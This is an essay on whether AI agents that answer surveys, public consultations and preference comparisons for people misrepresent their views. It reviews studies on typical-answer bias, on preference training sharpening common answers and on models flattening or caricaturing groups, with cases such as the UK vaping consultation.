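Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often the paid annotators who compare chatbot replies let AI answer for them. This is a large gap, because their choices are the most direct route from people's preferences into a reward model.

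The closest evidence comes from other paid tasks. Xu and Malkin cite Veselovsky and colleagues, who estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of MTurk workers used a language model to summarise a text. Rilla and colleagues cite a later paper from the same group, which found that up to 24 per cent of workers used one even after the researchers had asked them not to. (Gordon and Rothschild co-wrote that later paper.) The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work.

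It's hard to know how far this carries over to preference annotation. A chatbot saves effort on a summary by doing the writing. An annotator who compares two replies writes almost nothing, but she may have two long answers to read, and an agent can spare her that. Pay gives little reason to expect better behaviour, since Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour, close to what Huang and colleagues paid their raters. But companies that buy preference data may screen annotators more strictly than a university screens survey participants.

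It would also be hard to tell when an annotator has delegated a comparison to a language model. There is no pasted text to find, and an annotator who often agrees with a model may share its preferences, as people in OpenAI's 2025 consultation usually did. Developers may have measured the problem privately, but there seem to be no public estimates for comparisons, users' thumbs-up ratings or alignment assemblies.

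### The UK's vaping consultation

Public consultations are easier to flood than survey panels, because most let anyone respond. Between October and December 2023, the UK government asked for views on its plans to restrict smoking and youth vaping. Its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) states that the government received 118,756 responses and rejected 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, as the work of bots. The rejected entries didn't follow the form's route for human respondents. Many were duplicates, and they arrived in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

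Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath made a freedom-of-information request and published their findings in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the rejected responses answered just three questions, and over 99.9 per cent of the rejected responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the government had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the responses it accepted, 79.6 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent against.

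The evidence doesn't support press coverage that called this an AI attack. Bot Mutiny traces the AI label to the *Guardian* newspaper and notes that the paper never states what technology the senders used. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) refers only to bots and automated responses. None of the rejected entries contained written text, the one part of the form where a language model would have been useful, and an ordinary script can tick the same boxes 90,000 times.

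Maani and Gilmore had to rely on the health department's judgement of which submissions were fake, because the department refused to release technical data about them. They suspect a coordinated campaign but could not say who was behind it.

If the department was right, these responses were fabricated and made a minority view look like an overwhelming majority, which is the reverse of what people fear from delegation. If 90,000 real people had asked agents to respond, the department could not have deleted the entries so freely, and the entries would probably not have arrived as identical copies from a few addresses.

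### When a company supplies the AI

A 2026 dispute in the European Union is closer to that harder case. The European Commission had consulted the public on stricter tobacco rules. Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, reports that an investigation by two Dutch news outlets, Pointer and NOS, attributed about 30 per cent of the responses to AI. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, by the anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac, links nearly all of those responses to one writing tool provided by the tobacco company Philip Morris.

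The company described this as helping people take part. It said it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable and denied steering anyone, according to DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. A group of Dutch lung specialists disagreed, saying the tool helped opponents of the rules build their arguments and offered nothing to supporters.

If real people chose to use the tool and held the views they submitted, these were assisted answers, and each person had a right to send one. But if the lung specialists are right, the tool helped only one side. Someone who was undecided, or who wanted only some of the rules, could have ended up with a fluent objection to all of them. The same could happen in an AI alignment consultation if participants wrote their comments with a chatbot made by the company whose rules were under discussion.

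### A wider surge in submissions

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for similar pressure in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and courts to public participation. They searched for surges in the number or complexity of requests. They included a case only if AI could plausibly make submissions easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. They kept 84 cases, in 11 countries, out of 2,288 candidate services.

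Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. The cases include comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local planning consultations in the UK and a consultation on Japan's energy strategy, but most involve courts and other public services. In almost every case, people seemed to have used a language model to write the text and then submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

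The 84 cases can't show how often AI answers for people, because Schmitz and colleagues selected cases in which somebody had already blamed AI. An official with a growing backlog may blame it too readily. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of the surges, and some of the increases they plot began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Still, the cases suggest that assisted answers are already common enough for officials in many countries to notice, while delegated answers are not.

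Some of the extra submissions are presumably welcome, because AI may help people be heard who find official forms confusing or write poorly in the national language. A consultation can lose an uncommon view when the people who hold it find it too hard to respond, as well as when an agent misreports them.

Governments can deter a flood of submissions with fees, limits on submissions or a requirement to appear in person. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most cases, and governments can introduce them much faster than they can hire staff or redesign a service. But these measures also make it harder for people to take part, and a fee that a tobacco company can easily afford could keep out a shift worker with something unusual to add. Schmitz and colleagues would prefer governments to prepare early by checking which services are most vulnerable and building digital identity into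 them. An identity check would have stopped most of the fake vaping responses, but it would do little about a verified citizen who asks an agent to fill in the form.

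## Why would an agent give the typical answer?

An agent that fills in a form for a verified citizen may choose answers she would not have given. Minorities suffer most from these errors if the agent has typical-answer bias, the tendency to give the most common answer more often than people do.

An agent could give the typical answer because it guesses the most likely one, because its training favours familiar text, or because it knows too little about its owner. Running many agents on a few models could spread that answer further. Almost all the evidence comes from models that researchers asked to write text, take tests or imitate people, so agents acting for real owners may behave differently.

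### Guessing the likeliest answer

Suppose 100 people each ask an agent to answer a question for them, and the possible answers are A and B. The agents can't tell these people apart and have only one useful fact, which is that 70 per cent of such people favour A. An agent built to be right as often as possible has to answer A. All 100 agents do so and 70 of them are right, but the data then contains no B answers, even though 30 of the people favour B.

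The agents could instead answer in proportion, each picking A with a probability of 70 per cent. The total would then be about 70 to 30, which matches people's actual preferences. But an agent is right only if it and its owner both pick A (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both pick B (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so only 58 per cent of people have their own preference recorded. Of the 30 votes recorded for B, 21 come from agents whose owners favour A.

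Making agents more accurate for individual owners can therefore make their answers less representative of the population. A company that tests its agents one owner at a time would choose the version that is right 70 per cent of the time, and most customers would probably agree with that choice. People who favour B would lose out, because their chance of a correct answer would fall from 30 per cent to zero.

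Knowing a little more about each owner may not help. If something in a woman's messages raises the chance that she favours B from 30 to 45 per cent, A is still the better guess. Above 50 per cent, B becomes the better guess, and the recorded share for B can then be too high. Suppose the agents can pick out 40 of 100 owners, of whom 24 favour B, while only 6 of the other 60 do. If they answer B for those 40 and A for everyone else, they are right 78 times in 100, but they record B at 40 per cent instead of 30. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a test of eight models, those that stuck most closely to each assigned persona produced the most polarised populations, perhaps for a similar reason.

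Models often estimate the split in people's answers quite well, but reproduce it less accurately when they have to give one answer per person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares the two methods on US survey questions, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Models scored between 0.011 and 0.023 when they gave probabilities for every possible answer, and between 0.056 and 0.090 when they gave a single answer for each person. An agent filling in a form that accepts only one answer per person has to use the less accurate method.

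*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that agents also collapse to a default answer when researchers run a separate agent for each simulated person. Its solution is to estimate the whole distribution of answers first, then assign each simulated person an answer so that the totals match. A researcher can do that, but agents working for different owners have nobody to assign their answers. They would have to randomise, and few people would want an agent that chose their opinions at random.

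Many agents reason before answering, which may make this worse. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on shopping surveys and found that prompting them to reason explicitly narrowed the range of their answers and made them match people's answers less closely. The paper suggests this happens because writing out reasons commits a model to one justification.

A model that can tell people apart will do better at both predicting individuals and matching the population, so the trade-off isn't absolute. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) ranked 20 models on tasks that included economic games and personality questionnaires. GPT-5.6 Sol came 4th at predicting individuals and 11th at matching the population. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, came 18th at predicting individuals and 2nd at matching the population. But Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three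 on both.

### Training on what raters like

The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot could also push it towards common answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, and that training magnifies this preference.

Their derivation starts from the raw model, which gives answer y with probability p(y). Suppose that raters score each answer like this:

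r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

Here q(y) is the answer's true quality, and α is the extra credit for familiarity. The raw model's own probability stands in for familiarity, since it learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. Training then looks for a new set of probabilities that earns high scores without moving too far from the raw model. A number β sets the penalty for moving. This problem has a known solution:

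new p(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Putting the raters' score into it gives:

new p(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y) / β)

The new probability is thus proportional to the old one raised to a power, times a term for true quality. If raters like familiar text at all, α is positive and the power is above one. When two answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out and only the power changes the split between them. With a power of 2, a split of 70 to 30 becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84 to 16. With a power of 3, it becomes about 93 to 7.

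An agent's knowledge of its owner can still override the default answer if we count fit with the owner as part of an answer's quality, but the evidence has to be stronger after training. Before training, the clues about an owner need to favour B by more than 7 to 3. With a power of 2, they need to favour B by more than 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether raters favour familiar text, using a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to rate the more familiar one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which raw model measured familiarity.

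That is good evidence for a power above one, but it doesn't show that the power is 2. The power also depends on β, which developers choose. The estimate uses the average familiarity of each small piece of text, while the formula needs the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate can't be put directly into the formula. Preferring familiar wording also isn't the same as preferring common opinions, since a rater may reward a smooth sentence whatever view it expresses. Applying the result to an agent's vote on AI policy is therefore an inference.

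*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) looked for the effect in finished models by comparing five pairs of small open models. In most pairs, both models came from the same raw model but only one had gone through preference training. Each model simulated up to 150 people and, as each person, named the colour most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation".

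Every simulated person answered twice, which helps to separate differences between people from inconsistency in each person's own answers. On a measure of how much individuals really differed, human participants scored 15.8. No model came close to that score, and preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5. In a second task, the models judged which animals or politicians were most alike. Preference training cut the estimated chance that a simulated group held more than one concept of the same thing by about 8 percentage points. Real people differed more over politicians than over animals, but most of the models didn't show this pattern.

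A drop of 0.5 is small compared with the gap between models and people, so preference training is unlikely to be the main reason the models fell short on the colour task. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from an AI system, so any human liking for familiar text could affect the training only indirectly. The models are also very small by current standards, and one pair partly showed the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary too much on some datasets. This kind of training often narrows the range of a model's answers, but not always.

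Some of the lost variety also seems recoverable. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking chatbots for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, restored about two-thirds of the raw model's diversity in creative writing.

### Knowing too little about the owner

Take a woman who wants chatbots to give clear verdicts on contested questions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), she would say 90, and the average person would say 30. Her agent has seen a few messages that hint at her view, but people write all sorts of things for all sorts of reasons. A sensible estimate gives the clues some weight, w, and the average the rest:

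estimate = w × (what the clues suggest) + (1 − w) × average

The best weight depends on how reliable the clues are. It equals the variance of people's true positions divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors in the clues. Statisticians call the result shrinkage, because estimates shrink towards the average.

If w is 0.25 and the clues happen to indicate exactly 90, the estimate is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45. Her agent is off by 45 points, and if the form only offers "yes" or "no", the agent will probably answer "no" when she would have said "yes". For a man whose true answer is 40, the same rule gives 32.5, an error of only 7.5 points.

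Although every agent here makes the best estimate it can from the information it has, the standard deviation of the estimates is only √w times the true value, which is half here. An agent could avoid this by trusting the clues completely, but it would then make larger errors overall.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a pattern like this in four datasets. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from each person's answer and from a model's prediction of that answer. The two differences measure how unusual the person's answer was and how unusual the model predicted it would be. In the one dataset where they plotted these differences against each other, the predictions stayed close to the average however unusual the person's answer was. Across the four datasets, the predictions accounted for between 2 and 11 per cent of the variation in how far people's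 answers were from the average.

Changes in people's moods explain only part of this. In one of the datasets, about 2,000 people answered some of the same questions again, typically four weeks later. About 61 per cent of the variation persisted, far more than the models captured.

A lack of information about the person doesn't fully explain typical answers either. In another dataset, a language model with no description of the person accounted for 0.1 per cent of the variation. Demographic details raised this to 2.2 per cent, and the person's full earlier survey records raised it to 4.4 per cent. A simple statistical method using those records reached 9 per cent. It had the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question, but the comparison suggests that the records contained clues the language model didn't use.

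The models also did slightly worse than a rule that gives everybody the average human answer. A model that ideally combined this average with clues about each person should do at least as well as the rule. One likely reason for the shortfall is that a model has to estimate the average too, and its estimate can be wrong. In the dataset with the full survey records, the models' averages and the human ones had a correlation of 0.77, which is high but leaves room for sizeable errors. An agent with little information about a person therefore falls back on its model's estimate of the typical answer, which may differ from the typical answer among the people taking part.

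Demographic labels are a particularly poor substitute for knowing someone. Murthy and colleagues found in experiments that giving a model a race, gender, age, home town and job added less variety to its answers than giving it unrelated or scrambled text.

### Many agents on few models

If agents err independently, many of their errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 agents each rate a proposal from 0 to 100, and each is typically wrong by 10 points in one direction or the other. With independent errors, the average rating is off by only about 0.3 points. But if the agents run on the same few models, their errors may be correlated. For n agents whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the error in the average is:

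σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7 points, and another thousand agents would hardly improve it.

Sharing a model makes any bias in that model harder to avoid, but it doesn't by itself make answers typical. People could avoid a shared bias by using agents from different companies, as long as those companies' models have different biases.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that different models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests, and scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it, and two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help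 page.

Those scores are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Some convergence remained against this higher baseline, as pairs from the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a newer set of 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the answers still compared time to a river.

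But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable set of human answers to show whether models do so more often than people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set from online workers, then left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of it. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that their comparison was not a matched baseline.

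Tests with right and wrong answers avoid that problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

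*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote among them discarded correct answers that only a few models gave, so it was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

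These results apply only partly to delegation. An exam question has the same right answer for everyone, and some wrong options would tempt people too. Agents also receive different information from different owners, which should make their answers less alike than those of models answering the same exam questions, but this effect is weaker when agents have learned little about their owners.

### What better models and more personal data change

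If an agent knew exactly what its owner would say, the most likely answer would be the right one, and the agent would not need to fall back on the average. More personal data should therefore weaken both of these causes, if the data is relevant to the question. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, a model captured far more of the differences between people on ten questions about policies they supported than on 29 other questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) likewise found that simulated people came closer to real ones on politics and values than on personality and leisure. These results are mildly encouraging for questions about how AI should behave, if people's wider politics are a good guide to what they want from a chatbot.

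Better models alone have helped less. In Ahn and colleagues' study, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted people's departures from the average no better than GPT-4.1. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that as two models become more accurate, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will coincide.

In the most recent comparison, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), Ye, Huo and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash infer people's personality traits from their Reddit posts. The models' scores varied only 38 to 41 per cent as much as people's own reports. Scores from Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, varied 52 per cent as much.

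On other tasks, the three larger models predicted individuals' answers slightly better than Qwen3.6 (39 to 42 per cent correct, against 38 per cent). But they were worse at simulating the results of social science experiments. In one study, each model gave the same answer every time within conditions where people had disagreed. Ye and colleagues attribute this to preference training. That fits the sharpening argument, but the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether preference training is the cause.

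What a model is trained to do may matter more than how capable it is. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 further on human answers and on simulated answers matched to published results, its accuracy at predicting individuals rose to 50 per cent, and the results of its simulated experiments came much closer to the real results. Huang, Xie and colleagues found that training on human behaviour improved the match with the population by 46 to 63 per cent, but individual predictions by only 4 to 12 per cent.

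Ahn and colleagues examined an existing model that other researchers had trained on people's earlier answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting which people held which unusual views. An organiser who checked only the totals would see minorities of roughly the right size and miss that they were largely made up of the wrong people.

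## Do AI-generated answers vary less than people's own?

When a model has little information about the people it answers for, its written answers usually vary less than those people's own. Its multiple-choice answers often vary less too, sometimes so little that nearly everyone in a group seems to agree. But models also exaggerate the differences between groups, and in one large test their answers were spread more evenly than people's.

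### Written answers

In one survey that Xu and Malkin reviewed, by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34 per cent of people admitted to using AI. The three researchers surveyed about 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting it would not affect anyone's chances of joining future studies. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that about a quarter sometimes used AI for help with open-ended questions, and fewer than a tenth used it very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

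Zhang, Xu and Alvero then compared text from language models with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT, so no chatbot could have written them. The AI answers were more alike and more positive than the human ones, especially on sensitive questions that involved describing social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models' descriptions of these groups were neutral and abstract.

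Researchers usually measure similarity by using software to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checking how close the lists are. They measure positivity with software that scores the emotional tone of the words. Both scores can reflect style as well as opinion, so texts can become more similar without anyone's view disappearing. But tone can carry information. Someone who writes that she is sick of being lectured by a chatbot wants change more urgently than someone who would "appreciate a more neutral tone", and a developer reading the second version might not bother to act. Janet Xu gives the example of a workplace survey on diversity, where pleasant AI-written answers could hide discrimination.

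The comparison also sets purely human text against purely AI text, while most people who get help probably contribute something of their own. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used more than 880,000 texts to study what happens when models polish or rewrite existing text. The models preserved the core content, but the variance in the writing's complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent. If that holds for public consultations, a person who drafts a comment and has a chatbot tidy it up will mostly keep her position but lose some of what is distinctive about her style.

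Xu is more worried about people who use a model's account of what others think, which is much closer to delegation. The effect may also differ between groups. People who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say they had used AI for writing.

### Asking one model many times

Multiple-choice answers leave less room for differences in style. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes an attempt to run 14 studies on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, instead of on people. In six of them, the planned analysis failed because almost every run gave the same answer to a key question, although people's answers had varied widely. The questions were on topics such as political orientation and moral judgement, which have no correct answer.

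A model with no information about a person doesn't always fall back on the most common answer. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 39 models and found that much of what looked like opinion came from the order and labelling of the options. After the researchers adjusted for this, the models tended to spread their answers evenly. An even spread also hides people's real views, but it makes minorities look larger. On a yes-or-no question, a 20 per cent minority would appear as about half the population.

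### Nearly 400 kinds of American

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested whether describing a person to the model brings back some variety. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd whose opinions people adopt without thinking.) They used two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, and sorted 6,475 respondents into 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. They then told GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 to answer as a person of each kind, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each option.

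Among the real respondents, 55 per cent favoured a path to citizenship for unauthorised immigrants, with conditions such as paying back taxes. Another 17 per cent wanted citizenship without penalties, 15 per cent wanted a temporary guest worker programme, and 12 per cent wanted to treat them all as felons and deport them. The table shows how often more than 95 per cent of a group gave the same answer.

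| Who answered | Abortion: near-unanimous groups | Immigration: near-unanimous groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Almost all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Almost all |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Almost all |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | Fewer than the larger models |

The figures for people are probably too high, because the groups averaged only about 16 respondents and a group of one is always unanimous. The true gap between people and the larger models is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

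With groups weighted by their share of the population, GPT-4 matched people's answers on immigration 55 per cent of the time. It would have scored about the same by giving citizenship with conditions as every person's answer, but the results would then have omitted the views of the roughly 45 per cent who chose something else.

The models made a different error on the abortion question. Half of the real respondents said that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, and 23 per cent would allow it only after rape or incest or when her life is in danger. When GPT-4 and the largest Llama model were given a person's sex, race and education, their leading answer was that abortion should always be available. When religion was added, their leading answer switched to the minority view, so the people most at risk of being misreported were in the majority.

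Li and colleagues attribute the uniformity to the models predicting the most likely answer. The smallest model's results fit this explanation, since it was the least accurate on abortion and gave the most varied answers. But the switch on abortion shows that a model can be confident about a group's typical answer and still be wrong. All four models had also been trained as chatbots, so the study can't separate the effects of that training from those of learning to predict text.

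### Groups as outsiders imagine them

Li and colleagues had models choose from a list, whereas Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) let them write free-text answers in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all from 2023, answered as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The researchers compared these answers with those of 3,200 people, some describing their own group's view and others imitating a group they didn't belong to.

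The researchers checked for flattening, meaning too little variety within a group, by counting unique phrases, measuring the distance in meaning between pairs of answers, and sorting the answers into categories to see how many different positions appeared. The models did flatten the groups, and raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

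The second error was that models often wrote more like outsiders than like members of the group. Four models described what it is like to have each identity, and their answers were compared on six measures, making 24 comparisons per identity. Models writing as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 of these comparisons, against 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. When GPT-4 gave views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". An agent told that its owner has impaired vision might bring it up in a consultation where she never would.

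This second error didn't appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, because identity made little difference to those answers. This is mildly reassuring about paid annotators, who do similar work, but less so about open consultations, where people explain themselves at length.

### Worse than giving everyone the average

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, gives good reason to doubt that models simply lose people's differences and leave the average intact, though most of the results above could fit that account. The study compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the study grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

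The models' answers for each group were less accurate than a rule that assigns every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Flattening alone can't make a model do worse than the rule. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of another, equally large, agree with a statement. The rule gives both groups 60 per cent and is wrong by 5 points each time. A model that shrinks the gap around the correct average, for example to 58 and 62 per cent, is wrong by only 3. A model can do worse than the rule only if it gets the overall level wrong, reverses the gap or exaggerates it. If it answers 40 and 80 per cent, it correctly shows which group agrees more but is wrong by 15 points each time.

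The last of these errors is caricature, and it can occur alongside a loss of variety within groups. For a yes-or-no question and groups of equal size, the variance splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of m_g(1 − m_g) + variance of m_g

Here m is the share of everyone who agrees, and m_g is the share in group g. The first term on the right is disagreement within groups, and the second is disagreement between them. For the people in the example, this comes to 0.24 = 0.2375 + 0.0025. For the model that answers 40 and 80 per cent, it is 0.24 = 0.20 + 0.04. The total and the overall 60 per cent are unchanged, but dissenters in the second group have fallen from 35 in 100 to 20, and the first group's majority has gone from agreeing to disagreeing.

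*Population Fidelity (2026)* similarly found that models can capture a pattern without getting the numbers right. In 134 of 164 tests, models captured some of the structure of the differences between groups, which the average rule ignores. But they were more accurate than the rule in only seven, and in the median test their error was about 56 per cent larger than the rule's.

The rule is a fair benchmark for a researcher estimating what groups think, but an agent that has to choose a single answer for one person can't follow it.

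### Which differences grow and which shrink?

Whether AI-generated answers vary less than people's own depends on the topic, according to Ratto, and models rarely identify which groups differ most. On some questions, models erased differences in access to services and other lived experiences but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality? (2026)* likewise found a weak or negative relationship between how much groups really disagree and how much they disagree in models' answers.

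Political party is the clearest case of caricature. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had 18 models predict people's views on a broad set of policy issues in a large US survey. The models relied heavily on whether a person was a Democrat or a Republican, and used other information about the person much less accurately. They were noticeably worse at predicting the views of people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents in Pew Research Center tests also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal.

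Other differences between groups tend to shrink in AI-generated answers. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, on surveys about economic inequality and national identity. The models made groups look too similar overall. They kept differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin.

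This study gave the models more information about each person than most studies do, including eight of the person's earlier answers in each prompt. In one version, the researchers kept those answers but swapped in the demographic details of another person chosen at random. The differences between groups then mostly followed the swapped details, not the people who had given the earlier answers. This is worrying for a Catholic who disagrees with most other Catholics, because the word "Catholic" could count for more than her own earlier answers, even though those might point towards her view.

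Some models rely less on demographic labels. *Readable, Faithful, Used (2026)* describes one whose answers hardly changed when the researchers replaced a person's entire demographic identity. The change was less than 2 per cent of the model's error and wasn't reliably in the right direction. A model like that would give much the same answer for people from very different groups. *Plausible but Not Valid (2026)* describes models that reacted to every demographic detail they received, including in ways not seen among real people, but used a narrower range of answers than people do.

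People without a clear opinion can also disappear from the data. On a question about vaccine safety, 26 per cent of survey respondents chose the neutral option, but the three models in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations (2026)* avoided it. The models seem to have inferred a position from each person's profile, even where the person may not have had one. In a Polis consultation, an agent could vote for or against a statement when the participant would have clicked "pass".

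"Flattening" therefore covers just part of the problem. An organiser who looked only for missing variety would not notice that a consultation had greatly exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans and left out most people who disagree with their own party.

### Do newer models do better?

Larger models are generally more accurate, but errors persist. Shor and colleagues compared models ranging from very small ones to the main commercial ones, and did not see enough improvement over time to suggest that the problems will resolve themselves. Wang, Shan and Ku found that larger models still flattened and reversed differences, and Ratto's results date from as late as December 2026. In Li and colleagues' study, increasing model size made answers more uniform.

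The results from 2023 models call for more caution. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect misportrayal and flattening to continue in models trained to predict ordinary online text, because such text rarely records who wrote it and because training to predict text rewards the more likely wording. They make no such claim about models trained in other ways, for instance on writing explicitly linked to the identities of the people who wrote it. The GPT-3.5 result is even older and, on its own, is weak evidence about agents people might use today.

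### From simulated people to real owners

An agent may know much more about its owner than the models learned from these prompts. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth? (2026)* reports that leading models improved substantially when they received real answers from the same survey, so tests that supply only demographic details probably understate what a well-informed agent could do. But an agent can also know less, since Li and colleagues gave their models each person's religion and education, which a newly installed browser agent may be unable to find out.

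The instructions differ too. A prompt that begins by telling a model it is male, Hispanic and Catholic practically asks it to act out those labels. Someone who tells her agent to finish a survey hasn't asked it to act out anything, so caricature may be less common in delegated answers. The agent might give its default answer instead, which would be closer to what happened with GPT-3.5. No one seems to have directly compared how the two kinds of instruction affect the answers.

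Some studies may also make models look more varied than agents would be. Li and colleagues recorded the probability a model assigned to each answer, so a model that assigned 80 per cent to one answer counted as representing a group split 80 to 20. Agents that each chose the most likely answer would all give the same one.

The 80 per cent figure for GPT-4 on abortion is good evidence that a model can make a divided group look unanimous, but it can't be used to estimate how many owners an agent would misreport. The people who delegate will not be a cross-section of the population, and they can correct an agent that gets them wrong. Models have also been trained on far more text about abortion and immigration than about whether a chatbot should sound human. Small details of the set-up matter too. Shor and colleagues found that giving models the same facts about the same people in a different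 order could shift the estimated level of public support by ten percentage points or more.

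## Does an agent that knows its owner answer more faithfully?

Knowing more about an owner usually helps an agent answer as she would, but the benefit ranges from large to barely noticeable. It seems to depend mostly on whether the agent knows something relevant to the question.

The evidence comes from digital twins, which are models that use a real person's interview, past answers or records to answer as that person. Researchers can ask the twin and the person the same questions and compare their answers one by one. Twins are the closest thing to a personal agent that researchers have tested on a large scale.

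### What "85 per cent" is a percentage of

For their 2024 paper *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues had 1,052 US adults each talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The researchers used each interview to create an AI twin of the participant. Each time they asked the twin a question, they put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

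The people answered the same questions, most of them from the General Social Survey, a long-running US academic survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The twins matched 68.85 per cent of people's original answers, while people's second answers matched 81.25 per cent of their first. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which is the source of the headline that the twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. That figure is relative to people's own consistency, and the twins still got nearly a third of the original answers wrong.

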